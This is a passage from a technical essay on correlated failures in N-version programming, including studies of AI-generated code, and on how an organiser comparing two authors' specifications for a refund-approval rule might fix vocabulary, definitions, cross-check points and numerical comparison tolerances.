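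This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several of the tools. The 21 programs that failed on at least one input form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different tools. An organiser who used two different tools from this group might therefore not have had two independent authors.

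The two experiments can be compared, though they used different sets of a million inputs. The last three rows for the students and the last row for the agents are calculated from the published counts.

| Per million inputs | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
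| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | about 37 | 131 |
| Average for three if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting does help on average, but much of the gain comes from outvoting a single bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs failed on about 173 inputs each, and voting by three would reduce that average only to between 112 and 140. The students' programs gained more from voting. Without version 22, the other 26 failed on about 358 inputs each, and voting reduces this to 41 or fewer.

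Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They gave 12 language models 224 programming contest problems to solve in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They removed every solution that failed a few basic tests, then examined how the rest failed. In about 66 percent of the pairs they analysed, the two solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On unusual inputs, such as very large or very small values, the share was 72 percent.

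Voting among three solutions achieved 0.43 of the reliability gain calculated for solutions that fail independently, and voting among five achieved 0.44. When all three solutions came from the same model, the share was only 0.27. Mixing languages helped a little and mixing prompts hardly at all, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

Using a stronger model alone can also be more reliable than pairing it with a weaker one. The most reliable pair of models solved 97 percent of problems by voting, while the best single model solved 98 percent. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. Among those they tested, stronger models had less in common with other models, but solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

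Solutions that fail on different inputs may still share a misconception. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty solutions and found that a single misconception often caused several patterns of failure. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged in it.

### A defective text or a hard problem

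The shared faults in these experiments may come from a defect in the shared specification or from a problem that is hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson attribute the shared faults in their experiment only to the difficulty of the problem. In their opinion, none of these faults involved an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. Nogueira and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that programmers interpret ambiguous specifications the same way, but Knight and Leveson did not conclude this.

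Bishop finds that the specification was the major cause of common faults in many of the other early experiments. Its usual defects were omissions and ambiguities that left programmers to make their own choices. In an experiment on reactor protection at KFK, a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. By then programmers had found and removed most of their own mistakes, and faults from the specification were more likely to remain.

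These findings are compatible, because Knight and Leveson started with a specification that an earlier project had already debugged. The NASA results show what happens while a specification is being debugged. The original specification contained many defects, and the organisers added their clarifications to it before certification. Certification still revealed several groups of faults caused by the specification, which programmers corrected. The third round of tests found no new faults of this kind, but some shared faults remained, mainly because of gaps in knowledge and incomplete analysis.

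Ron and colleagues are less consistent. They write that most of the errors go back to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis traces the most common mistake to using the wrong circle. Whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius has only one answer, so this looks like an error in geometry. They do identify an ambiguity about how to compare angles, but it affected far fewer programs. The problems in the study by Nogueira and colleagues were also stated precisely and had a single correct behaviour, so defects in the specifications are unlikely to explain much of the overlap there.

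The remedy depends on the cause. An organiser can repair a defective text by answering questions and sending each answer to everyone. If the problem itself is hard, a clearer text may not help much, and the organiser needs authors who find different things difficult.

### Applying the results to specifications

Two people who write specifications for comparison work from the same instruction, such as the sentence about refunds of 500 dollars or more. Comparing their specifications exposes an ambiguity in that instruction only if they read it differently. In 15 of the 20 NASA programs, the same fault appeared, partly because of unclear wording. The experiments give some reason to check the instruction before hiring a second author, and to expect shared mistakes even if the instruction is clear. They also suggest that two copies of one AI model make a poor pair of authors.

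The size of the effect may be different for specifications. Most of the figures above come from running programs on random inputs, where a mistake that affects many inputs counts for more than one that affects few. An organiser may care most about a rare situation in which a mistake would do great harm. Programmers can also run their code and correct it before anyone compares it, which people who write specifications usually can't do unless they use a language that a computer can check.

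These experiments also cannot show whether to fix a vocabulary, because none of them compared vocabularies. Knight and Leveson, the NASA group, Ron and colleagues, and Nogueira and colleagues all gave every programmer the same specification for a given task. Knight and Leveson's specification even included a glossary, names for the inputs, and a fixed form for the results, so all 27 students worked with a shared vocabulary. Fixed terms may have prevented some misunderstandings and caused some shared omissions, but the results cannot separate these effects. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give some authors a vocabulary, let others choose their own terms, and check both groups' specifications against the same list of correct answers.

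## Choosing which parts of the vocabulary to fix

Knight and Leveson fixed several parts of the vocabulary at once. An organiser can also fix only some parts, for example by giving both authors the same names and letting each decide what the names mean. The parts that can be fixed, from least to most restrictive, are names and types, units and identifiers, definitions, sentence patterns, and the intermediate results at which the specifications are compared. Fixing each part prevents different translation artifacts and can cause different common errors.

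### Names and types

The least an organiser can fix is a signature, which lists the terms and their types. For example, it might contain "amount", which is a number for each refund, and "approved", which is true or false for each refund. A signature prevents authors from using different words for the same thing. Without it, author A might write "amount" and author B "refund value", and software comparing the texts would treat them as unrelated. It also prevents authors from using the same word with different types. If A treats "approved" as true or false, and B treats it as a record containing a manager's name and a time, someone has to decide which records count as "true" before comparing the rules.

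The two-name signature hid the split refund because it had no name for an order. Adding names places little burden on the authors, since they can have a name for the order without writing a rule about orders. Restrictive types are easier to overlook than missing names. If "approved" can only be true or false, neither author can require the approval to come before the refund, or forbid managers from approving refunds to themselves. An organiser can keep such rules possible by including in the vocabulary who approved a refund and when, even if most rules depend only on whether an approval exists.

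A name can also introduce something that isn't in the instructions. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) mentions a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in no legal text or administrative material. If an organiser built a signature from the input fields of such a system, both authors might write a rule about beggars. A refund agent could have the same problem if one of its tool descriptions still contained an old field such as "VIP customer". Checking every name against the instructions before the authors start would catch this.

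### Units and identifiers

An author who knows only that "amount" is a number could count it in dollars or cents. If A uses dollars and B uses cents, the same threshold is 500 for A and 50,000 for B. Software that ignores the units will report a difference for every unapproved refund whose number lies between those two values. Fixing the unit removes all these false differences, and it is hard to see what anyone could learn from letting the authors disagree about it. It does not settle how close two calculated amounts must be to count as equal.

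Some choices that seem to be only about units are really rules. Suppose a customer paid 460 euros for an order when a euro was worth 1.05 dollars, and returns it when a euro is worth 1.10 dollars. The refund is worth 483 dollars at the old rate and 506 dollars at the new one, and it needs approval only at the new rate. If the organiser tells both authors to use the old rate, just to make their numbers comparable, neither is likely to ask which rate the company wants.

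Identifiers matter when a rule groups things. For a limit per customer, the authors need a way to tell whether two refunds went to the same customer. If the organiser chooses the account number as the identifier, the authors can't disagree merely because one used account numbers and the other email addresses. But both specifications will then miss a person who opens two accounts and receives 300 dollars on each.

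### Definitions

Suppose the organiser defines "approved" as "a manager has clicked 'approve' in the refund system". The authors can no longer disagree about whether a signed ticket also counts, so that false alarm disappears. However, if managers let their assistants use their logins, a click does not prove that a manager agreed, and an assistant's click will count as approval under both specifications. A wrong definition affects every rule in both specifications that uses the term.

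Suppose an organiser is deciding whether to fix a definition, and there are two possible definitions, one of them wrong. If two authors choose independently, and each chooses the wrong one with probability *p*, both are wrong with probability *p*². When only one is wrong, comparing their specifications can reveal the mistake. If the organiser fixes the definition and is wrong with probability *q*, both authors are wrong with probability *q*. Fixing the definition therefore reduces common errors only if *q* is less than *p*².

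For example, if *p* is 0.2, then *p*² is 0.04. An organiser who guesses no better than the authors makes a common error five times as likely. An organiser who gets a reliable answer from the company might be wrong with probability 0.01, which makes a common error a quarter as likely. That answer also saves the reviewer from checking a difference that would otherwise arise with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If authors tend to choose the same wrong definition, as the experiments with programs suggest they might, both are wrong more often than *p*², and the organiser can be somewhat less reliable and still make common errors less likely.

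### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Authors who define their own terms can disagree widely even about a simple rule. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), later a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement.

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write programs that decided whether violations had occurred and issued mock tickets. The programs used speed limits and the speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, says that each student wrote a separate program without collaborating.

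One group of students had to implement the "letter of the law" and another its intent. The researchers wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and explained it orally to the third group.

Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports results for two of the groups on a 66-minute drive. The group that followed the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, while the group that followed its intent issued one. The driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Since every student wrote a program, the ticket counts are probably averages or typical results.

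Much of the spread could come from two decisions that the rule leaves open. One is whether several consecutive readings above the limit count as one offence or many, a question the researchers raised. The other is how much speeding to tolerate. Ars Technica notes that most police officers allow 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. Some tolerance was also practical, because hills pushed the car above the limit even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

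An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose the speed limit *L* is 55 miles per hour and a sensor records the speeds 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 53, 58, 59, 54 and 56. One program issues a ticket for every reading above *L* + *m*, where *m* is the tolerance. Another issues a ticket only when a reading is above *L* + *m* and the previous one was not, so an unbroken run of speeding counts once.

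| What counts as an offence | Tolerance *m* | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 0 | 6 |
| Every unbroken run above the limit | 0 | 3 |
| Every unbroken run above the limit plus tolerance | 2 | 1 |
| Every unbroken run above the limit plus tolerance | 10 | 0 |

All four versions can use the same names, types and units, so a signature alone would not have made them agree. The programmers would have needed a definition of an offence.

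The word "refund" has the same problem. Author A's rule requires approval for two payments of 300 dollars on one order if they count as one refund, but not if they count as two. An organiser might define a refund as a single payment just because the payment system stores it that way, without noticing that this decides how A's rule treats split refunds.

The speed-limit results also suggest that a short instruction can influence a whole group, since the "letter" and "intent" groups produced such different numbers. The detailed specification came closest to a shared set of definitions, but the accounts by Ars Technica, Beyer, Practical Ethics and Robohub, a robotics news site, don't give the number of tickets from the group briefed on it. They therefore don't show how much it narrowed the spread.

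The researchers recommended drafting a software specification and testing the programs rigorously, to keep the programmers' interpretations from varying so widely. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they also concluded from the results that someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide seemingly minor details. In the calculation above, such a person has a lower *q* than a programmer who guesses.

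The ticket counts measure agreement, not correctness, because nobody had established how many tickets the drive should have produced. Many of the programs may not have been what the programmers wanted. When the researchers asked them whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, nearly all said no. According to Robohub, one said yes, but only if she could build in an exception for herself. Even if all the "letter of the law" programs had issued the same tickets, the programmers might still have rejected the result.

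### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Escher and colleagues did look at correctness. They gave fifteen teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a tool that tells people how the law applies to their circumstances. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded the teams' conversations and more than 100 hours of their screens, then analysed how the teams interpreted the statute.

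Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and presented the law as stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants did not notice the errors in their own tools. The researchers attribute the errors partly to the fact that computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers also learn to weigh economic, moral and political considerations.

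If two tools turn away the same people who qualify for relief, comparing the tools would not reveal the mistake, because they agree about those people. The comparison would reveal mistakes if the tools were too strict about different cases.

The experiment also suggests that people can read the same text and still understand it differently. Escher and colleagues cite a proposal that legal analysts and software engineers should use "shared artifacts to build shared understanding", but they describe the existing guidance on developing legal software as untested. Their experiment varied who was on each team but not the terms the teams had to use, so it cannot show whether an agreed glossary would have helped.

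### Sentence patterns

A controlled language also restricts how authors combine words. It might allow only sentences of the form "The agent must not [action] if [condition], unless [exception]". RegelSpraak, a Dutch language for writing tax rules, is a real example. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, classes it as a controlled natural language.

How much a controlled language helps depends on the ambiguity. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, distinguishes three kinds in legal texts:

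- **Syntactic ambiguity:** a reader can parse one sentence in several ways, for example because it mixes "and" and "or" without clear punctuation.
- **Structural ambiguity:** separate passages give conflicting amounts for the same quantity, or leave it unclear which passage applies first.
- **Conceptual ambiguity:** the text leaves the meaning of a term open, often on purpose.

Sentence patterns are most useful against syntactic ambiguity. Consider the rule "The agent must not refund an order that is over a year old or over 500 dollars and lacks approval". One reader may think that approval is enough to permit any refund. Another may think that approval matters only for large orders, and that the agent must never refund an old one. They disagree about an approved refund of 100 dollars for a two-year-old order. A controlled language could prevent this by requiring a separate sentence for each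 restriction:

- The agent must not refund an order if it is over a year old.
- The agent must not refund an order if it is over 500 dollars, unless a manager has approved the refund.

These sentences express the second reading. An author who prefers the first would add "unless a manager has approved the refund" to the first sentence as well. The controlled language can express either reading, but each author has to choose one. If they choose differently, the comparison will show it, whereas two authors who both copied the ambiguous sentence would appear to agree even if they read it differently.

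The main reason to treat form and meaning separately is that fixing the form of a sentence can make a real disagreement easier to see, while fixing the meaning of its terms can remove the disagreement before anyone sees it. Merigoux considers syntactic ambiguities relatively simple to resolve and conceptual ones a bigger problem, although this is his judgement and not a measured effect.

Patterns that leave something out can still cause both authors to make the same errors. If every sentence must begin "The agent must not", neither author can require the agent to tell a customer that a refund is waiting for approval.

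Rules for resolving conflicts carry a similar risk. Suppose the language lets any permission override any prohibition. Both authors allow refunds on orders cancelled within 24 hours, and both forbid refunds of $500 or more without approval. If a customer cancels a $900 order after an hour, both specifications let the agent refund it without approval. The company may have wanted to require approval, but neither author chose the rule that decides the case.

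For conceptual ambiguity, an organiser can fix a name and leave its definition to the authors. Merigoux describes a similar option for legal software, where the program asks the user to choose between several interpretations of a provision. He adds that providing many interpretations is expensive and that developers often can't foresee them all.

Suppose both authors must use the term "large refund", but each writes their own definition of it in a separate sentence. A reviewer can first compare the two definitions, then put the same definition into both specifications and compare those. Any remaining differences come from something other than the meaning of "large refund". The reviewer can then raise two separate questions with the company, such as what counts as a large refund and who may approve one.

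### What N-version programming fixes

N-version programming has to fix some things because other software runs the versions side by side. Avizienis says the specification for each version should define the functions the program must perform, its inputs, its initial state and its time limits. It should also name cross-check points, where the surrounding software compares specified outputs from all the versions, and recovery points, where that software can restore a failed version.

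For each of these points, the specification states how to compare the results. It gives how much numbers may differ and lists other acceptable differences, such as extra spaces in text. It also states what should happen after each outcome, including a lack of consensus among the versions.

Avizienis wanted to leave the programmers as much choice as possible in everything else. Specifications for a single program often include advice on how to solve the problem, and he recommended systematically removing such advice because it makes the versions less diverse. The specification could even require the teams to use different algorithms, programming languages or tools, or to have different training. Knight and Leveson's criticism of the UCLA specification shows that this principle is hard to follow.

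### Cross-check points for specifications

In the refund example, the organiser could require both authors to define the total refunded on an order so far, and compare the totals as well as the final decisions to make differences easier to trace. If the totals differ, the authors have probably counted refunds differently. If the totals match but the decisions do not, the reviewer can look at the rules that use the total.

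A cross-check point can also reveal a mistake that doesn't change the final decision. Suppose 300 dollars of an order has already been refunded, and the agent is about to refund another 700. Author A's definition wrongly leaves out earlier refunds and gives a total of 700 dollars, while author B's gives 1,000. Both specifications require approval, so comparing their decisions doesn't reveal the mistake. Comparing the totals does, before the mistake affects a case where the second refund is 300 dollars.

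The disadvantage is that a cross-check point gives the authors a hint about how to solve the problem, so Avizienis's argument against such advice seems to apply to cross-check points too, though this is an inference. If the organiser asks for a total per order, both authors have a reason to think of split refunds, which is useful if the company wants to prevent such refunds. But an author who would otherwise have thought of a limit per customer may now assume that the limit should apply per order.

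More cross-check points restrict the authors further. Suppose the organiser asks for the total on the order, then whether it exceeds a threshold, then whether an approval exists. Both authors have to divide the problem into these steps and can differ only in how they carry out each one. An author who prefers to start from the losses the company wants to avoid may not need any of these values, but still has to supply them. The organiser may have hired two authors because they work differently, and these requirements remove much of that difference.

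Merigoux's distinction between two kinds of legal specification helps in deciding where to put cross-check points. Some laws describe a calculation step by step, as tax law does for the amount someone owes. Others only state requirements for the result. For example, a university may design its own admissions process, but the result must not discriminate against protected groups.

If the company's instruction sets out a calculation, the organiser can use its steps as cross-check points without adding new ideas. If the instruction only says that nobody should receive large sums without review, any intermediate total is the organiser's own addition, so it is safer to compare only the decisions the two specifications give in particular cases. Merigoux notes that lawyers and programmers already use such cases as common ground, because a lawyer can decide what should happen without reading the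 code. But cases cannot cover everything. The French income tax program, for example, has thousands of input variables, and many combinations of them trigger special provisions.

An organiser who wants intermediate results without influencing the authors can ask for them after both specifications are finished. If an author never defined a requested quantity, the organiser will learn that too.

### Deciding which terms to fix

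A reasonable policy is to fix a term only if its meaning is not in question. The meaning is in question if two sensible definitions would lead to different decisions in some situation, and nobody with the authority to choose between them has done so. For example, a company that trades only in US dollars can safely fix "dollar", but not "refund" until it decides whether two payments on one order are one refund or two.

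People may be fairly good at recognising vague terms. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions such as "originality", which in an essay could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. They call a description softer if it allows a wider range of valid interpretations. Participants tended to agree on which descriptions were softer, and their ranking matched how varied people's interpretations were. Participants' judgements also changed systematically when the researchers clarified a description.

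The study measured how much interpretations varied, not whether they were correct, since "originality" has no single correct meaning. It also dealt with descriptions of texts, not rules of behaviour. Still, it suggests that asking a few people to rank the proposed terms by how many ways they could be read would be an easy precaution. They would probably put "suspicious refund" near the top and "order number" near the bottom.

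However, a ranking may miss terms that look precise but aren't. The researchers in the speed-limit experiment chose their rule for its simplicity, and few people would have expected "exceeding the limit" to produce anything from no tickets to hundreds. So it is also worth trying each term on awkward cases, such as a driver who goes over the limit for one second or a customer who receives two payments on one order.

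*VisTaxa* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible model for agreeing on terms, although it covers classifying historical charts rather than writing rules. Three coders each created categories for a batch of 100 images and labelled the images. They then met to settle the categories' names, definitions and arrangement, revised their labels separately, and met again to discuss the remaining differences. They repeated this for four batches and ended with 51 categories. The coders used a glossary to align their language, but could keep and record differences they couldn't resolve. The procedure was designed to produce a consistent classification, and there was no answer key to check it against.

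The useful idea for an organiser is to let people propose terms before giving them a shared list. Meetings in the middle are less suitable when the purpose is to find mistakes, because one author may persuade the other to share a wrong idea. The organiser can collect and return the terms instead:

1. **Collect terms separately.** Each author reads the instruction and lists the terms they expect to need, before seeing any shared vocabulary. The organiser keeps both lists. If only B lists "total refunded on the order", A may have overlooked it.
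2. **Fix names, types and units.** The organiser merges the lists, chooses one name for each concept, and keeps concepts that only one author listed. This may give A an idea that came from B, but the original lists still show who thought of it.
3. **Look for competing definitions.** For each term, the organiser tries to find two sensible definitions and a situation in which they lead to different decisions. If there is no such situation, the organiser fixes the definition.
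4. **Ask the company about the rest.** If the company chooses a definition, the organiser fixes it and records who made the choice. If the company has no answer yet, the organiser fixes only the name, and each author writes a definition.
5. **Let authors add terms.** An author who needs a new term gives it a name, a type and a definition, using the fixed terms where possible. The addition goes to the organiser and not to the other author.
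6. **Examine the additions.** If only one author added a term, the reviewer asks whether the other had no need for it or did not think of it.

For the refund rule, the organiser could fix the terms "dollar" and "order number" immediately. The company would have to decide what counts as one refund and whether a manager's click is enough for approval. If it could not decide, A and B would each write their own definitions. If B then added the term "total refunded to the customer in 30 days", the organiser would have a reason to ask the company whether it wants a limit per customer, even if B's rule turned out to be too strict.

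## Agreeing on how numbers are compared

Two authors can agree on what a term means and still calculate different values for it. They may round at different points when adding up the total refunded on an order, for example, and get totals a cent apart. If a rule compares the total with a threshold, that difference can determine whether the agent has to ask a manager.

The Research Triangle Institute had this problem in an earlier experiment with three programs for the anti-missile system. According to Knight and Leveson, some programs seemed to have failed only because they did equivalent calculations in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all 27 students in their own experiment the same function for comparing real numbers and told them to use it for every such comparison.

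The function REALCOMPARE compares two numbers to six significant digits and returns "less than", "equal" or "greater than". On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. An ordinary test of whether the sum is greater than 0.6 would give different answers for the two sums, but REALCOMPARE treats both as equal to 0.6.

Knight and Leveson's comparison function in effect fixed the meaning of "less than", "equal" and "greater than". It may have prevented many false failures, but the experiment had no group without it, so the number is unknown. The function also created a new kind of difference, between calculations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at six digits, even though these terms looked safe to fix because nobody was arguing about them.

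### Angles and cosines

One of the fifteen conditions in the anti-missile problem is true if three consecutive points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε. The angles are in radians, so π is 180 degrees, a straight line, and the angle must differ from it by more than ε.

A programmer can calculate the cosine of an angle from the coordinates without calculating the angle. Between 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine falls as the angle grows, so with unlimited precision, comparing cosines gives the same result as comparing angles. Four of the 27 programs compared cosines.

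The shortcut fails because the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. Suppose ε is 0.0005 and three points form an angle of π − 0.0007, which is smaller than π − ε, so the condition should be true:

- **Comparing angles:** the angle is 3.14089 and the threshold is 3.14109. The function returns "less than", and the condition is true.
- **Comparing cosines:** the cosines are −0.999999755 and −0.999999875. They are the same to six digits, so the function returns "equal", and the condition is false.

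Near 90 degrees, by contrast, the cosine is close to zero, so six significant digits can distinguish two angles that the function would treat as equal.

This fault made each of the four programs fail on between 71 and 206 of a million inputs, but more than one program failed on the same input only eight times. Comparing any two of the four would therefore have exposed nearly all of these failures, even though the programmers had made the same wrong assumption.

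### One angle measured in two directions

Ron and colleagues gave their AI agents the same kind of comparison function. The program they used as the standard of correctness measured the interior angle, which is never more than π (180 degrees), and checked whether it was less than π − ε. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, instead measured 2π minus that angle and checked whether the result was greater than π + ε.

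If the interior angle is θ, the rest of the turn is 2π − θ. In exact arithmetic, θ < π − ε whenever 2π − θ > π + ε, and the reverse is also true. At six significant digits this breaks down, because the last digit of a larger number can stand for a larger amount. Suppose ε is 3 and θ is 0.141591:

- **Interior angle:** the function compares 0.141591 with 0.141593 and returns "less than", so the condition is true.
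- **Rest of the turn:** the function compares 6.141594 with 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so it returns "equal", and the condition is false.

Ron and colleagues counted the Gemini programs as failing on such inputs, but blamed an ambiguity in the specification about which angle to use.

### Whether these are errors

The second case was more a mistake in the shared vocabulary than an ambiguity, because two reasonable items in it were incompatible. In the glossary of the original specification, Knight and Leveson explained that an angle can run clockwise or counterclockwise and told programmers that they could use either. This would have been good advice if the programs had compared numbers exactly. With the supplied function it was wrong, and a program could follow the glossary, use the function as instructed, and still fail.

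The programs that compared cosines are harder to excuse, because the specification requires a comparison of angles and nothing in it allows cosines instead. However, Knight and Leveson counted any difference from their "gold" program as a failure, and that program had rounding errors of its own.

Odyssey Research Associates (ORA), a company that checked programs by formal proof, objected to this method after studying programs that Syracuse University students had written from the same specification. In ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), Douglas Hoover and Daryl McCullough point out that different numerical methods can give different true-or-false results in marginal cases, even though neither program is really faulty. They doubt that Knight and Leveson were right to call some of the programs faulty.

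Their own standard is looser. They call a program asymptotically correct if it could reach any desired accuracy on a sufficiently accurate machine. Comparing cosines seems acceptable by this standard, provided the comparison function becomes more accurate as the machine does. The straight-line fault described earlier, where programmers forgot one of two cases, would remain an error on any machine. So would two errors that ORA found in the Syracuse programs, a wrong formula and a variable read before it was given a value.

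The programs' outputs really do differ in these marginal cases, so the differences are not translation artifacts. They are not useful disagreements either if both answers are acceptable. Pullum's *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications correctly resulting in multiple solutions* calls such cases "multiple correct results". The four outcomes described at the start of the comparison don't cover them, because those outcomes are defined as if two right answers were always the same.

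The assumption that programs fail independently would not hold even if cosines were accepted. Cosines caused at most 71 + 3 × 206 = 689 failures across the four programs. If all of those failures had coincided with another program's failure, at least 566 of the 1,255 joint failures would remain, compared with about 127 expected by chance.

### Why a tolerance cannot guarantee agreement

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) explains that when programs base decisions on comparisons of numbers they have calculated with finite precision, nobody can guarantee that the decisions will be consistent. Correct programs may produce completely different outputs for a problem that seems to have only one solution. A vote among them may then have no majority, even though none has failed.

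Treating close numbers as equal moves the boundary where two programs can disagree but doesn't remove it, and a wider tolerance only moves it further. Suppose a rule applies to totals greater than 500, and the comparison function rounds to six significant digits. A total of 500.0004 then counts as equal to 500, while 500.0006 counts as greater. Two programs whose results differ by 0.0002 can no longer disagree around 500, but they can disagree around 500.0005.

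A tolerance can still make disagreements rarer because prices are often round numbers. Many orders may come to exactly 500 dollars, but hardly any calculation will give 500.0005. This may be the best reason to supply a function like REALCOMPARE.

With three or more authors, a tolerance can also give inconsistent results. If totals within five cents of each other count as equal, then 500.00 equals 500.04 and 500.04 equals 500.08, but 500.00 does not equal 500.08. Whether the authors seem to agree then depends on which two the reviewer compares.

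N-version systems often accept small differences between numerical outputs, but this doesn't work when the output is a decision. Totals of 499.99 and 500.01 dollars are close, yet one version might issue a refund while the other asks a manager first, and there is no intermediate outcome. The decision can also affect later ones. If another rule bars further refunds on an order once a manager has reviewed it, a two-cent difference today could block a 100-dollar refund next week.

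### Two refunds in euros

Suppose both authors now use author B's rule, which requires approval once the total refunded on an order reaches 500 dollars. A customer who paid in euros receives refunds of 227.26 and 227.28 euros, both at a rate of 1.10 dollars per euro. The authors calculate the total in different ways:

- **Convert each refund, then add:** 227.26 euros is 249.986 dollars, which rounds to 249.99. The other refund is 250.008 dollars, which rounds to 250.01. The total is 500.00 dollars, so the second refund needs approval.
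- **Add the euros, then convert:** the sum is 454.54 euros, or 499.994 dollars, which rounds to 499.99. The second refund does not need approval.

Agreeing on the meanings of "amount" and "dollar" and on the exchange rate would not have prevented this. Knight and Leveson's function would not have helped either, because 500.00 and 499.99 differ within the first six digits.

Suppose the organiser adds a tolerance of one cent, so that 499.99 dollars counts as reaching 500. Both methods now require approval for these two refunds. But if the second refund had been 227.27 euros, converting each refund would give 249.99 + 250.00 = 499.99 dollars, which needs approval, while converting the sum would give 499.98 dollars, which does not. Without the tolerance, the authors would agree that this case needs no approval.

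### Choosing a remedy

According to ORA's report, a rule about a calculated number can state exactly how to do the calculation, or it can allow either answer near the threshold. An organiser who is comparing specifications to find mistakes can also do neither and leave the difference for the reviewer to see.

These options hide different things. The table shows what a comparison would reveal in the euro example and in two other cases, which are explained below the table.

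| Difference between the authors | Fix the order of calculation | Mark 499.99 to 500.01 dollars as undecided | Leave the difference visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| They round at different points | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| They use exchange rates from different days | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| One writes "500 or more", the other "more than 500" | Visible | Hidden | Visible |

**Fixing the order of calculation** removes the rounding difference. The organiser might tell both authors to convert each refund when the agent issues it, round to the nearest cent, and add the results. But the authors then lose their freedom over the whole calculation, including parts unrelated to rounding. Suppose a customer is refunded 240 euros when the rate is 1.10 dollars per euro, and later 230 euros when the rate is 1.05. Converting each refund at its own rate gives 264.00 + 241.50 = 505.50 dollars, while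 converting the sum at the later rate gives 493.50. The company should decide which it wants, since the 12-dollar gap would remain even without rounding, but an organiser who fixed the order to avoid a one-cent difference would never see that gap.

N-version systems have a milder form of this remedy. The programs could compare their totals at a cross-check point, select a single total, and use it in the next decision. Each program could calculate its total differently, but all of them would need to produce a total at that point.

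**Marking a band as undecided** lets the authors calculate as they like, and ORA considers this more suitable for a requirements specification than prescribing the method. In ORA's general form, *P*(*x*, *y*) means that output *y* is right for input *x*, and ≈ means "close to". The weaker requirement *P*′(*x*, *y*) holds if *P*(*x*′, *y*′) holds for some *x*′ ≈ *x* and *y*′ ≈ *y*. In the refund example, a decision is acceptable if it would be right for some total very close to the actual one.

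The band has to be wide enough to cover the rounding. The authors' totals can differ by one cent with two refunds and by up to five cents with ten. A wider band can hide more real disagreements, and the band always includes 500.00 dollars. If one author writes "more than 500" where the instruction says "500 or more", the mistake affects only totals of exactly 500.00 dollars, so the band hides it completely. An organiser can avoid this by using the band only for amounts converted from another currency. The final specification still has to state what the agent does when a total falls inside the band. Asking a manager is cautious and would rarely be necessary.

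A band around the threshold also doesn't help if the calculated number jumps. One condition in the anti-missile problem depends on how far a point lies from the line joining two others. If those two points coincide, there is no line, and the program must use the distance to their shared position. ORA shows that when they almost coincide, the distance to the line can be anything from zero to nearly the full distance to that position. A tiny change in the data can therefore change the result completely.

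One of ORA's suggestions for such cases is to assume that any two points are either identical or clearly apart. This was reasonable for Knight and Leveson's tests because they had rounded all coordinates to the nearest 0.1 (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*).

**Leaving the difference visible** doesn't restrict the authors, but the reviewer has to deal with it. How much work this takes depends on how the reviewer looks for differences. If totals are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 dollars, a random test will rarely land within a cent of 500. Software that searches for any case where the two specifications differ might find one of these immediately, then thousands more. The reviewer would have to recognise their common cause and exclude them together.

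Changing the inputs slightly can help the reviewer recognise borderline cases, but it cannot show that they are harmless. Knight and Paul Ammann tried using small changes to make faulty programs recover. They took inputs on which programs from the original experiment had failed, moved each radar point by 0.01, and ran the programs again. This removed the failures for four of the seven faults they studied, but for another, the program still failed 98 percent of the time. All seven were faults in the code, even those that affected only a very narrow range of inputs.

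A better check for the refund example is to repeat both calculations without rounding. The totals for 227.26 and 227.28 euros are then both 499.994 dollars, so the difference came only from rounding. With two exchange rates, the totals are still 12 dollars apart.

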